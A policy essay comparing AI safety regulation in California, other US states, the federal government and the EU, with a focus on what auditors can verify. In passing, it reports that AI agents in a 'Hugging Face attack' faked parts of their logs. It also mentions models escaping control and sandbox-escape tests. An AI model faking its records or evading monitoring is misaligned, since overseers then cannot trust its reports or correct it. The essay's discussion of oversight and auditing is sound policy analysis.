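Illinois took the more cautious path of following SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Illinois, like New York, adopted a framework inspired by the California law. The Illinois law therefore requires as little of the science as SB 53 does, and a company can comply with either by reporting truthfully on weak tests. Having three states follow the same model still makes disclosures easier to compare and gives companies less reason to complain about conflicting state rules.

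At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

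The companies will choose their auditors before they know the minimum that the auditors will check. This order is workable, since an auditor can spend the first weeks learning how a company works and what records it keeps. But a company that hires this early can also choose an auditor whose methods suit it, and may have some influence over what the auditor later treats as adequate.

Internal controls are a sensible subject for early standards because an auditor can inspect them. Examples include who may turn off a monitoring system, who must approve a test with internet access, and whether the safety team can stop a release. The Accord's main problem is that it is voluntary. A company that misses the December deadline breaks a promise to the president, which could embarrass it or hurt its business, but the Accord does not impose the legal duties that the California recommendations would create.

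Newsom's office presented its recommendations as an alternative to Washington's voluntary approach and asked Congress to adopt them, or at least treat them as a minimum. Kuang thought federal regulation was unlikely, noting that Trump remained committed to faster AI development and had called the industry's appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

### Europe set the duties first

The European Union legislated before technical standards were ready. Article 55 of its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been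 able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law deals with immature methods mainly by requiring developers to use evaluation protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Companies must stop using tests that their field has abandoned, but they don't have to run tests that don't exist yet. This standard resembles reasonable care, except that a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt.

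The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer can show compliance by signing and following the code, or in some other way. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories are expected to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to reveal a model's full ability and for safeguards that people may get around.

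The code also covers a shortage of outside evaluators. Signatories should generally use them, but a company that searches and cannot find qualified ones may continue without them. The company must still decide whether the risk is acceptable and count the extra uncertainty against itself, though it makes the first judgment of how much. By contrast, California's legislature responded to the same shortage in 2025 by postponing and then dropping an audit requirement in SB 53.

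Europe did postpone other duties because standards were late. These duties cover "high-risk" AI systems, which are defined by their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to comply. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

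The postponement did not affect the duties where the science is weakest. Methods for measuring whether hiring software makes errors or treats groups differently are older and better tested than methods for predicting whether a frontier model will escape control. Slow committees caused the delay more than missing knowledge did. Frontier duties could start on time because a code written in less than a year was an adequate starting point. Europe's frontier rules are a closer parallel to California's than the delayed rules are, and they support legislating before standards are ready. People who want California to wait can still cite the delay as evidence that a law is hard to apply without standards.

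### What an auditor can check

Mandatory audits might suit an immature science, because an outsider can examine a company's claims even if neither is certain the model is safe. Critics reply that auditors have nothing reliable to audit against. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what the pitfalls are.

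The criticism is right about one kind of audit, where the law requires the auditor to judge whether a model's risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The auditor lacks the same measurements the developer lacks, and has no equivalent of an accountant's reporting framework.

Auditors can check a company's conduct by random sampling. Suppose a standard requires monitoring to be on whenever agents run, and a company has left it off in 2% of runs. An auditor who checks the logs of 150 random runs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance of missing them all is 0.98^150, or just under 5%. Random sampling works here, unlike in tests for jailbreaks, because no attacker is choosing the runs. But the auditor needs complete and genuine logs, and agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of theirs, so a standard for record-keeping has to come first.

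Auditors can also test particular safeguards, for example by trying to escape a sandbox or steal dummy credentials. A successful attack clearly shows that the safeguard failed. If no attack succeeds, the auditors should report only that the safeguard withstood their attempts in the time they had.

The public may read "independently verified" as "safe". Becerra's demand for "verification, not pinky promises" is fair, but it makes verification sound more conclusive than present methods allow. A law could reduce the misunderstanding by requiring auditors to report separately on whether the company followed its procedures, how its safeguards performed, and what remains unknown about the model. It would also have to specify what happens if an auditor cannot reach an opinion. The audit is a form of disclosure if the company may release its model anyway, but if it may not, the audit becomes a kind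 of license and the argument about who should bear the burden of proof returns.

Funding is another difficulty. According to Stan, OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and one investigation costs $400,000 in tokens. That is a small amount for a leading developer but a large one for a nonprofit or a state office. Payment alone does not make an inquiry worthless, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. But OpenAI had also set the limits of METR's inquiry, and a client that controls both the budget and the questions can prevent an embarrassing finding without editing the report. The state could collect a fee from every developer and pay the verifiers itself, so that a company could not punish an unwelcome investigation by withholding credits.

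The praise for the recommendations does not resolve these objections. Andrew Freedman called them "a detailed roadmap" for independent oversight, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wanted Newsom and the legislature to act immediately. Newsroom America took these reactions from endorsements collected in the governor's own releases, so they do not show what companies or skeptical researchers thought. Reich complained that a developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models do. The comparison is a good argument for more oversight, but food inspectors can measure temperature against a legal limit, and the objection is that AI safety has no equivalent test.

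### Building the capacity to verify

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favor a more gradual approach in the Carnegie study, which came out on November 10, eight days before the recommendations. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, but they write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They say California will need stronger institutions for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

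They warn that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's approach for years. The worry about lock-in therefore applies to a disclosure law too, and it suggests that a state should learn to evaluate the evidence it already receives before requiring more. Without qualified staff, a regulator may approve whatever companies submit or reject it for the wrong reasons. Verifiers can also learn from the first audits which standards are clear enough to enforce.

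This is a strong case for investing in verification, but a weaker one for postponing every binding rule until that investment is complete. Some duties need few experts, and how much capacity the state needs depends heavily on which companies the law covers. Suppose eight frontier developers each release six models a year, and an outside assessment takes six people four weeks. Assessing every model would take 1,152 person-weeks, or about 25 full-time staff. Assessing one model from each of 1,000 AI companies would take more than 500 staff. California could find 25 assessors sooner than 500, so it would make sense to apply baseline standards to all companies, as the recommendations propose, but reserve intensive testing for the largest developers at first.

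Waiting is also risky, because a legal deadline can itself help an auditing industry develop, as the committee that considered SB 53 argued in 2025. A fixed date and early funding would address much of the Carnegie group's concern, provided the legislature did not cancel the requirement as the date approached.

The study's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California Report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, works for the California office that receives incident reports. The study discloses all three moves. People with this knowledge are useful to companies, regulators and auditors, and many will work for more than one of them. If California made people wait several years after leaving a developer before becoming auditors,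 auditors would be more independent, but the rule would also exclude many of the people who know how these companies test their models.
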